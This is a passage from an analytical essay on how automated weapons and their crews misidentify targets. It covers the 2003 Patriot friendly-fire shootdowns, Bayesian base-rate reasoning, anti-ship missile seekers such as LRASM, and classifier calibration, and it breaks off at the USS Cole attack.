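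Eight teams is a small sample, and a simulator cannot reproduce gunfire or a jammed gun. The results are also more relevant to the *Stark*'s error than to the *Vincennes*'s. A display that helps officers notice and act on real threats would have helped the *Stark*. For Flight 655, the relevant measure is how often crews drop a false suspicion, and an increase in defensive actions doesn't measure that. Less talk could help or hurt, depending on whether it removes the coordinator's shouting or the quiet remark about a commercial aircraft.

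In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher studied how officers rate air contacts. They examined cues including a contact's origin, IFF replies, altitude, speed, radar emissions and distance from an airway. In their model, an officer first matches the contact to a profile of a kind of aircraft, then checks each cue against that profile and raises or lowers the threat rating where they differ. Officers give some cues more weight than others.

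The model gives a version of "scenario fulfillment" that doesn't require panic. Once the *Vincennes* crew had chosen the F-14 profile, radio silence matched it, and so did the missing radar signals, because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The climb was the strongest sign that the profile was wrong, but it was the one fact the captain could not see on his own screen.

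## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the arithmetic of rare threats

The Aegis computer on the *Vincennes* measured the airliner's climb correctly, but the crew got it wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of the American Patriot air-defence system made the wrong identification itself. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado bomber and an American F/A-18 fighter, killing all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

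### How Patriot sorted its tracks

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer compares each radar track's speed, height and path with stored criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile. One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions and so threatens the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the lack of an IFF reply also counted towards classifying a track as a hostile missile.

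In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how much control the system's operators have. In semi-automatic mode, the computer cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot a supervised autonomous weapon. Operators can abort a missile in flight, but they have few ways to influence the computer's decision before launch.

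The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hardly any friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will tolerate mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use automatic mode. But short-range ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army kept the practice.

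In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A Pentagon advisory committee, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, operational tests had already exposed misclassified tracks, but the problem was neither fully fixed nor covered in training. Hawley had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right, but the Army's own board of inquiry made much the same criticism and said that crews had learned "rote drills" instead of judgement.

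### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, following the published speeds and heights. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

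The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The airmen did not know they needed the procedure for returning with a failed IFF. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, though, a Mode 1 query would have gone unanswered too.

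The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew also lacked information from outside the battery. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

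US investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day or two later (accounts differ), a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot did the right thing and suggested he may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

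A pilot over Iraq whose warning receiver picked up a missile radar had good reason to think it was Iraqi. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the campaign, lists 436 reports of active Iraqi missile radars, while the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. The comparison is rough because one figure counts reports and the other counts batteries.

Patriot had many false alarms besides the aircraft it shot down. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff to confuse the radar and call controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock. An account in the AI Incident Database cites Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery the F-16 hit. He described operators watching incoming missiles appear on their screens and wondering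 whether they were real.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody returned the launchers to ready. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from the Karbala area when a Patriot computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories called "ghost tracks".

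The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant for them to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found White's aircraft but no ballistic missile.

US Central Command published a different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre deliberately ordered two launches. Central Command did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's version does, and his team had read the inquiry documents, so it is probably more reliable. In both versions, a person gave the order that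 led to the launch. The standby rule had put a human decision back into the process, but the officer relied on the same false track as the computer.

### What the counts imply

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) in 30 days, and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1, though the two figures give nearly 4,600 to 1. Iraqi aircraft don't change the ratio, because Iraq's air force flew no sorties during the invasion, according to Haulman's *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (2015). Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more missiles that Patriot crews did not engage because of where they were going to land, and the U.S. Air Force recorded 19 launches in all. Even with 19 missiles, there were more than 2,000 friendly sorties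 for each one.

Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, which sounds like an excellent record. But American batteries fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of them were friendly, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% by adding the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired.)

The two labels also differed greatly in accuracy. American batteries fired ten times at tracks the computer labeled as ballistic missiles and were right nine times, but the one time they fired at a track labeled as an anti-radiation missile, they were wrong. Armed forces normally launch anti-radiation missiles from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft were flying. A track with that label was therefore almost certainly not an Iraqi missile, however well it matched the criteria. The coalition itself fired 408 anti-radiation missiles during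 the campaign.

Sorties are a rough denominator. Many tankers and transports never came near a battery, and excluding them would raise the error rate above one in 20,000. But a single flight could pass several batteries, which would lower the rate per encounter. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries in the millions, enough for even a very unlikely failure to happen eventually.

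### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how the rarity of threats combines with the strength of the evidence. Let T mean that a contact is a threat, H that it is harmless, and E that a certain piece of evidence has appeared. P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence given that the contact is a threat. The probability that a contact is a threat and also produces the evidence is P(T) × P(E | T), and it is also P(E) × P(T | E). Setting the two equal gives P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E). The same steps give P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing the first result by the second removes P(E):

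$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid H)}$$

The odds of a threat after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds before the evidence are the base rate expressed as odds, so a base rate of one in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999.

For Patriot's ballistic-missile launches, the odds before any evidence were 9 missiles to 41,000 friendly sorties. The batteries fired on all nine missiles and on one friendly aircraft, misclassified as a ballistic missile, in 41,000 sorties, so the likelihood ratio was 41,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 1 that a target fired on as a ballistic missile really was one. One launch in ten was still wrong, even though the evidence was 41,000 times more common with missiles than with friendly aircraft. Such a high ratio is possible only because a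 ballistic missile moves so differently from an aircraft.

A missing IFF reply was far weaker evidence. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. If it had failed on 1% of friendly sorties, a rate chosen purely for illustration, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine ballistic missiles.

Most of what a warship can observe about a small boat is much weaker evidence than a ballistic trajectory. In this invented example, one in every 1,000 boats that approach a warship is an attacker, and a sensor raises the alarm for 95% of attackers and 5% of harmless boats. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. After one alarm, the odds that the boat is an attacker are 19 to 999, so the alarm is right about 2% of the time. The table follows 100,000 approaches and adds a second and a third sensor,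 equally accurate and independent of the first.

| Alarms, all from independent sensors | Attackers flagged (of 100) | Harmless boats flagged (of 99,900) | Chance that a flagged boat is an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 95 | 4,995 | About 2% |
| Two | 90 | 250 | About 27% |
| Three | 86 | 12 | About 87% |

People tend to expect an alarm from a "95% accurate" sensor to be right 95% of the time. They confuse the share of attackers that trigger an alarm with the share of alarms that come from attackers. If one approach in 20 were an attack (prior odds of 1 to 19), a single alarm from the same sensor would be right half the time.

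A captain who waited for all three alarms would miss 14 attackers in every 100 and lose time. The percentages alone don't settle whether to fire, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. In the 1991 war, a timing error in Patriot's software let one Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran, where it killed 28 American soldiers, while the false alarms of 2003 led to the deaths of three men.

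### Cues that fail together

The table assumes that a harmless boat that sets off the first sensor is no more likely than other harmless boats to set off the second. In practice, whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause another. Suppose the second sensor still detects 95% of attackers but gives a false alarm for 60% of the harmless boats that set off the first. Its alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, and a boat that sets off both sensors has about a 3% chance of being an attacker, instead of 27%.

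Something like this happened on 2 April, when matching reports from two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post. If neighbouring radars following the same aircraft caused the ghost track, the second battery's report was almost worthless as confirmation, because the fault that misled the first battery could easily have misled the second.

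The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fewer independent cues than it seemed. The missile label was already based partly on the lack of an IFF reply, so a crew that read the label, sent a query and treated the silence as confirmation would be counting the same transponder failure twice.

An operator can also provide a further cue, but only with information that the computer lacks. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had to overrule the machine. That argument is persuasive for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had no good view of the airspace, though a minute's delay might have been enough to prevent the shootdown. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, with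 users' feedback arriving too late to change the design. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes a setting the Army added later, called Weapon Safe, which requires explicit consent before each engagement. It would probably have prevented the accidental launch in Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown. In Central Command's version, the operators believed the target was a missile and would have consented.

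### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate is a share of a group of cases, so it depends on which group is chosen. The 4,000-to-1 ratio covers the whole campaign, so nobody could calculate it until the campaign was over. In March 2003, a planner might have looked back to 1991, when Iraq had more than 700 combat aircraft and American pilots shot down 32 of its aeroplanes, not counting helicopters, or to the years since, when Iraq rarely sent warplanes to challenge patrols over its no-fly zones. The 1991 record suggests that some Iraqi aircraft would attack, while the later record suggests that hardly any would.

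Even the size of Iraq's air force was uncertain. The U.S. Air Force put it at about 325 combat aircraft at the start of the 2003 war, while Haulman, using a 2002 reference book, counts 135. The higher figure is close to the 322 that he says survived the 1991 war, so it may have been out of date.

Narrowing the comparison group can make a much bigger difference. A battery near Ali Al Salem could have compared the Tornado with other tracks descending towards the base instead of with all flights in the region. Nearly all of those descending tracks were coalition aircraft coming in to land, so a descent there was hardly evidence of an attack. The computer's criteria were written for anti-radiation missiles in general and took no account of a nearby runway.

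In principle a narrower group is better because it resembles the current case more closely. But it also contains fewer past cases, and for a new enemy or weapon there may be none. Narrowing the group also creates a risk of counting the same fact twice. If the base rate covers only boats that head straight for the ship, that course cannot count as further evidence of an attack.

The choice of group does not always matter. With either 2,000 or 4,600 friendly sorties for each Iraqi missile, a crew should have been very suspicious of a hostile label based on weak evidence. In the invented example, the choice matters a great deal, because a single alarm is right 2% of the time if the group contains one attacker in 1,000 and 50% of the time if it contains one in 20. Two captains with identical sensors could disagree about whether to believe an alarm, and the sensor readings would not show which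 was right.

### When war starts

Base rates can also change overnight. Iraq launched its first surface-to-surface missile of the war at 20:09 GMT on 20 March 2003, and Patriot units in Kuwait destroyed it. A crew that estimated the chance of a missile attack from the previous month's experience would have put it close to zero. This is the best objection to building a peacetime base rate into a weapon or a crew's habits, since the first real attack would look like one more false alarm. The *Stark*'s crew had seen many Iraqi aircraft fly past before one attacked.

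War doesn't make every threat more likely by the same amount, though. By the time the Tornado came in to land, Iraqi ballistic missiles had been a proven danger for just over two days, but that was little reason to expect an anti-radiation missile. The number of friendly objects in the air also rose. When the main air campaign began on 21 March, the coalition flew more than 1,700 sorties, including 504 cruise missiles. An alarm becomes more credible only if the number of attackers grows faster than the volume of friendly and neutral traffic.

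After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing even in self-defence without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission in time, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By his account there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the restriction did no harm, though the same order on 20 March could have been disastrous.

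### Enemies who change the evidence

Likelihood ratios depend on how attackers behave, and attackers can change their behaviour once they know what a defender looks for. If disguise cut the sensor's detection rate in the invented example from 95% to 50%, about 1% of alarms would be correct instead of 2%. The effect would be larger among boats that set off no alarm, where the proportion of attackers would rise from about one in 19,000 to about one in 1,900.

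Disguise therefore weakens evidence that a contact is harmless, as Admiral Crowe pointed out about civil IFF codes after the *Vincennes* shootdown. Some signs are harder to copy than others. A valid Mode 4 reply requires the right encryption key, but an enemy pilot would only need to learn the route to use one of the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended for coalition aircraft.

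In 2003, Iraq got missiles past Patriot without disguising them. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who found that the system could not handle Iraq's cruise missiles, which flew close to the ground. Patriot's record of engaging nine out of nine threats includes only ballistic missiles.

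## Anti-ship weapons that pick out their own target

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question their computer's label. With many anti-ship missiles, no one has that chance, because the missile makes the final identification itself, far from the people who fired it. Near the end of the flight, a seeker in the nose, usually a small radar and sometimes a heat-sensing camera, switches on, finds a ship and steers the missile into it.

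### Practice shots that hit real ships

On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile without a live warhead at a target ship on the US Navy's practice range off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* and killed a crewman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The aircraft had fired from beyond visual range of both ships. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) adds that the target was a hulk and that the missile's guidance system had locked on to the freighter.

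The Navy said the *Jagvivek* was in restricted waters. Her captain said range staff had given him a course to steer and told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear. If he was right, they knew which freighter was nearby but had no way to pass that information to the missile. A Harpoon of that period searched for a ship-sized radar echo roughly where the pilot had sent it, and the *Jagvivek* produced one.

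On 1 July 2016, a sailor on a Taiwanese patrol vessel mistakenly switched a Hsiung Feng III missile from simulation to combat mode and gave it a simulated target 40 nautical miles away, an unnamed defence ministry source told Defense News (2016). The missile flew about 75 kilometres (40 nautical miles) and hit a 60-ton trawler, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016). It killed the skipper and injured three others. The matching distances suggest that the missile flew to the simulated target's location, searched, and hit the trawler it found there. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* notes that the most advanced anti-ship missiles carry imaging sensors that compare targets with stored pictures, but that the Hsiung Feng III does not. Taiwan built it to fire in salvos at Chinese warships in open war.

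The evidence is thinner for the Iranian support ship *Konarak*, which a missile hit on 10 May 2020, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. Dahlgren's *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) reports that the frigate *Jamaran* fired a Noor missile at a training target that the *Konarak* had just released. According to DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020), state television said the ship had not put enough distance between itself and the target, but Janes notes that the navy's own statements gave no details. If the missile's seeker detected two echoes close together, it might well have steered for the larger one. But the damage would have been the same if the crew had aimed at the wrong ship, so the case doesn't establish that the seeker selected the target.

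Official explanations of such accidents usually blame a person. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that Taiwan's defence ministry blamed missteps and procedural violations, and that a senior naval officer also cited a lack of clear instructions. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. It used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. The cause was human error, not the mechanical fault in the gun that was first blamed, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let operators see what the gun is pointing at. It is fair to blame the sailor in Taiwan for the launch, but he did not choose the trawler as the target. If the missile's seeker had been able to reject a small fishing boat, the missile would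 probably have fallen into the sea.

### Limits on area, time and type

Most homing missiles hit the right ship because it is the only one in the seeker's view. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains that crews launch such a missile at a particular target and use tactics to ensure that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. The seeker sees a narrow field for a short time, so it needs little ability to tell ships apart. These tactics failed off Hawaii, where a second ship was in view.

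A loitering weapon can search for a target for much longer than a conventional missile can. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies up to 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the pilot already knows of a particular radar to fire at. The Israeli Harpy can search for at least 2.7 hours. Its operator chooses a region and a kind of target, and may never learn which radar it attacks. The Harpy's sensor need not be more advanced than the HARM's.

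On this basis, the two researchers call a weapon semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only targets that a person has chosen, and autonomous if it finds its own. Critics object that any missile with a seeker already selects a target. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then be more than seventy years old and the debate would be about nothing new. That is a good reason for treaty drafters to use their definition, but the definition is less helpful for misidentification because it depends on what the user intended. The Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek* was semi-autonomous under this definition, but it still misidentified the ship, and the strike killed someone.

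The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), in service from 1982 to 1994, could outrange the sensors of the ship that fired it, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. The target might have moved a long way by the time the missile arrived. TASM could fly a search pattern to look for it, but could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant ship nearby. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Paul Scharre for the book *Army of None* (2018) that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The risk might have been acceptable in all-out war with the Soviet navy, but otherwise a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath also disliked the prospect of wasting an expensive missile on an empty patch of sea. This is one officer's recollection, but it is consistent with the missile's long range and the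 distance a target could move during its flight.

Suppose that a crew knows exactly where an enemy ship is at the moment of launch and gets no news afterwards. If the missile has to fly a distance R at speed v, and the ship can move at speed u, the ship may be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi \left(\frac{uR}{v}\right)^2$$

The area grows with the square of the range. The table shows this for Harpoon, the newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), and the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which fills the role TASM left empty. Army Recognition puts the Tomahawk's range at about 1,000 miles, and Capaccio (2025) reported in *US Navy To Field ‘Game-Changer’ Anti-Ship Tomahawk By September* that the Navy would start putting it on destroyers by late September 2025. The calculation uses Harpoon's speed of 684 miles per hour for all three missiles and a target speed of 30 knots. It also uses an invented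 density of one merchant ship per 200 square nautical miles and an invented classifier that flags 95% of targets and 5% of merchant ships.

| Missile | Range (nautical miles) | Flight time | Area the target may be in (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships in that area, on average | Share of flagged ships that are the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpoon | 67 | 7 minutes | 36 | 0.2 | About 99% |
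| LRASM | 500 | 51 minutes | 2,000 | 10 | About 65% |
| Maritime Strike Tomahawk | 870 | 88 minutes | 6,100 | 30 | About 39% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Its accuracy hardly matters with Harpoon, because there is usually no other ship to confuse with the target. At the longest range, most of the ships the classifier flags are merchant ships.

Updating the target's position during the missile's flight changes the result more than a better classifier would. If the update comes ten minutes before the missile arrives, the ship can move only five nautical miles in that time, so the area shrinks to about 79 square nautical miles, whatever the launch range. This may be why McGrath chose a data link over autonomy when Scharre asked which feature he would most want in a future missile. But an enemy will try to jam the link, and if the jamming works, the missile has to rely on its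 own sensors across the full area.

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target helps when civilian objects don't resemble those targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-class systems among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person triggering each shot. Most of these defend a ship or a base against fast incoming objects, and few civilian objects fly just above the sea at the speed of a missile. Military and civilian ships resemble each other far more, since a small tanker and a frigate can be the same length and move at the same speed.

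### How LRASM finds its ship

LRASM combines these limits with a seeker designed to tell ships apart. A person first chooses the target, and the missile carries the target's approximate position and description. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E) writes in *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* that the missile then flies by GPS to an initial point, where its own sensors take over to locate and identify the target and guide the missile in. In an early trial described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a B-1B bomber sent updates over a data link during the flight. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified a target representing a moving ship, and struck it at the planned point.

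The Navy does not publish how the verification works. In general, a missile of this kind can compare a contact's position with the predicted one, its radar transmissions with a stored list, and its shape with stored images. As with a crew's clues, the three checks together are stronger evidence than one alone only if each can be wrong without the others being wrong too. A warship can prevent the radar check by switching off its radars, and a long flight without updates makes the position check less reliable.

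People have argued publicly about whether LRASM "chooses" its target, and Scharre recounts that its maker, Lockheed Martin, changed how it described the missile. The company's website had called it "autonomous" in several places, but after a critical *New York Times* article in November 2014, the company replaced much of this wording with "semiautonomous". According to the later text, the weapon can "find and destroy its predefined target" among numerous ships, even where communications are jammed. It is semi-autonomous under Scharre and Horowitz's definition because a person decided which ship to sink. But if ten other ships are in the area, the software selects which of the eleven to attack as the intended target.

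The Navy is adding the missile to more aircraft. It finished the first phase of flight tests on the F-35C fighter in April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026).

### Type and status

Even a perfect ship classifier would provide only part of the information a captain needs. It assigns a contact to a type, such as frigate, tanker or trawler. Combatant status also depends on who operates the ship and whether their state is at war, neither of which is necessarily visible. A classifier that identified the *Konarak* as a naval vessel would have been correct, but she belonged to the same navy as the ship that hit her.

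A ship's type is the most reliable guide to its status when the ship is a large warship. If only one navy operates a class of destroyer, recognising the class is almost enough to establish the ship's nationality. If that navy's state is at war with the attacker's, little more is needed, although the crew may have surrendered. If several navies have bought the same class, recognising it is not enough to tell an enemy ship from a neutral one.

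Merchant ships are harder to judge because their legal status can change while their outline stays the same. A container ship is normally protected, but it can become a lawful target by laying mines or carrying troops for the enemy. The US Navy's two hospital ships are converted oil tankers, and the white paint and red crosses that mark their protection do not show up on radar. Small boats are the hardest to judge, because fishermen, smugglers and naval militias use the same kinds of boat. The old exemption for coastal fishing boats depends on what the crew are doing, so even a system that identified fishing boats with 100% accuracy would not establish that the exemption applies.

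Training a classifier to output "hostile" directly would only hide the problem, because the software would learn to recognise ships that look like the ones people labelled hostile in the training examples. If a neutral state enters the war or an enemy state leaves it, those labels become out of date even though no ship has changed its appearance.

AIS transponder broadcasts do not reliably solve this problem, because crews can falsify them. Enemy warships could escape a missile that spared every contact broadcasting as a merchant ship, while treating silence as hostile would endanger small fishing boats that carry no transponder. False broadcasts can also corrupt training data. Matching pictures of ships to their AIS records is a convenient way to label thousands of images, but it mislabels ships whose crews were broadcasting a false identity.

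### Forced choices and misleading confidence

Many classifiers can only choose among the types that their developers trained them on. The software gives the contact a raw score for each known type, written z₁, z₂ and so on, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, always makes them add up to one across the listed ship types, even when the ship is of a type not on the list. Suppose a contact scores 12 for frigate, 10 for tanker and 9 for trawler. Softmax gives an 84% probability that it is a frigate. Now suppose a vessel of a type absent from the training data scores 2, 0 and −1, a poor match for all three. Softmax again gives 84% for frigate, because it uses only the differences between the scores and ignores how high they are.

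Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs. The software might reject a contact whose highest raw score is too low, or one that lies too far from every training example in the classifier's internal measurements. Either test needs a cut-off, and making it stricter keeps out more unfamiliar ships but also rejects more genuine targets seen from a bad angle. Developers can tune the cut-off on the kinds of unfamiliar ship they anticipate, but an enemy may build or disguise a ship in a way they did not expect.

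LRASM has a "threat target library", which the Navy is expanding for the next version. If the library holds few of the harmless ships that the missile might meet, the nearest match to an unfamiliar merchant ship may be a warship. This will happen less often the better the library represents ordinary shipping.

Where engineers set the cut-off also depends on what the weapon can do after rejecting a contact. Scharre points out that a drone can return with its weapons unused, while a missile that finds no target is lost, and it can cost more than a million dollars. Rejecting a doubtful match therefore wastes little with a drone, but with a missile there is a financial reason, and in battle a military one, to accept it.

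The percentage itself may be wrong even for familiar ships. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the contacts to which it gives 90%. Testers measure the gap by sorting contacts into groups of similar confidence and comparing the two figures in each group. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps and weights each group by its size:

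$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of contacts in group b and N is the total number of contacts. In an invented test of 1,000 contacts, one group of 800 has an average confidence of 98%, but only 90% of its labels are right. The other 200 have an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of their labels are right. The error is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.4 percentage points. For a weapon, the first group matters most because it would attack those contacts.

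A simple correction called temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by two lowers the frigate's probability from 84% to 63%, but "frigate" remains the top classification because the order of the scores does not change. The correction brings an overconfident classifier's confidence closer to its actual accuracy on familiar ships, but it also gives the unknown vessel a 63% probability of being a frigate, because that vessel's scores differ by the same amounts.

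Calibration also depends on the mix of ships in the test. If half the test images show attack boats and half show fishing boats, a well-calibrated score of 95% has a likelihood ratio of 19. A single alarm in the earlier invented example has the same ratio, so the score is just as likely to be wrong where attackers are rare. An operator who sees "95%" cannot tell which mix was used in the test.

### Conditions outside the test range

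A classifier is usually less accurate on images that differ from those it was trained on. Such differences are common at sea. Haze and spray blur outlines, a ship seen bow-on shows little of its length, and a hull's heat pattern changes as the sun warms it or the engines slow. Crews can also alter a ship's appearance with canvas, paint or stacked containers. If the software's confidence scores were calibrated on clear-weather images, they may be too high in fog, where it is less accurate.

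Public test results for LRASM give little idea of how well it distinguishes its target from other ships. In fiscal year 2024 the Navy fired a salvo of four LRASM 1.1 missiles at one moving target in March and a single missile in July. DOT&E concluded that the missile can hit its target under benign conditions but that there was too little data to assess its effectiveness in operations. Its report mentions no other ships near the targets. If there were none, the tests could not show whether the missile would pick the right ship from several.

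Live firing could hardly establish how reliably the missile picks the right ship. Even if all five missiles hit and other ships had been present each time, five straight successes are consistent (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a true failure rate as high as 45%. To show that the missile picks the wrong ship less than 1% of the time, the Navy would need about 300 shots without an error. At a million dollars a missile, that would cost $300 million and cover only the conditions on the days of the tests.

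The Navy therefore relies on simulation for more realistic conditions. A simulator can produce thousands of encounters with fog, decoys and crowded shipping lanes, but its ships look the way its programmers expect ships to look. If the missile's library comes from the same data, the simulator and the library will tend to contain the same errors. DOT&E asked for more realistic open-air tests to check the simulations against, and repeated its advice from the year before that the Navy finish validating the simulations. The Navy had already fielded LRASM 1.1 in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began.

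## The fishing boats fired on in 2012 and the steps from warning to lethal force

Even a perfect ship classifier cannot show what the people aboard a boat intend, so crews warn the boat away and try to judge intent from how it reacts. In 2012, guards on two large ships took the lack of a reaction as a sign of attack and killed three Indian fishermen.

### What the attack on the Cole changed

On 12 October 2000, suicide bombers brought a small boat alongside the American destroyer USS *Cole* in the harbour at Aden, Yemen, and detonated it, killing 17 sailors. Small boats had already threatened warships in wartime. In World Politics Review's *In Unpredictable Persian Gulf, U.S. Avoids Tying Navy's Hands on Self-Defense*, the naval analyst Eric Thompson calls the bombing a "wake-up call" that such attacks could happen anywhere in peacetime.

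The Navy's inquiry examined 62 protective measures. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001), the crew had not followed at least 11 measures that might have prevented the attack or reduced the damage. These included identifying small craft as they approached and keeping fire hoses ready for boats that did not identify themselves properly. The admirals who reviewed the inquiry still found that the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew, according to a Navy release archived by the Federation of American Scientists.

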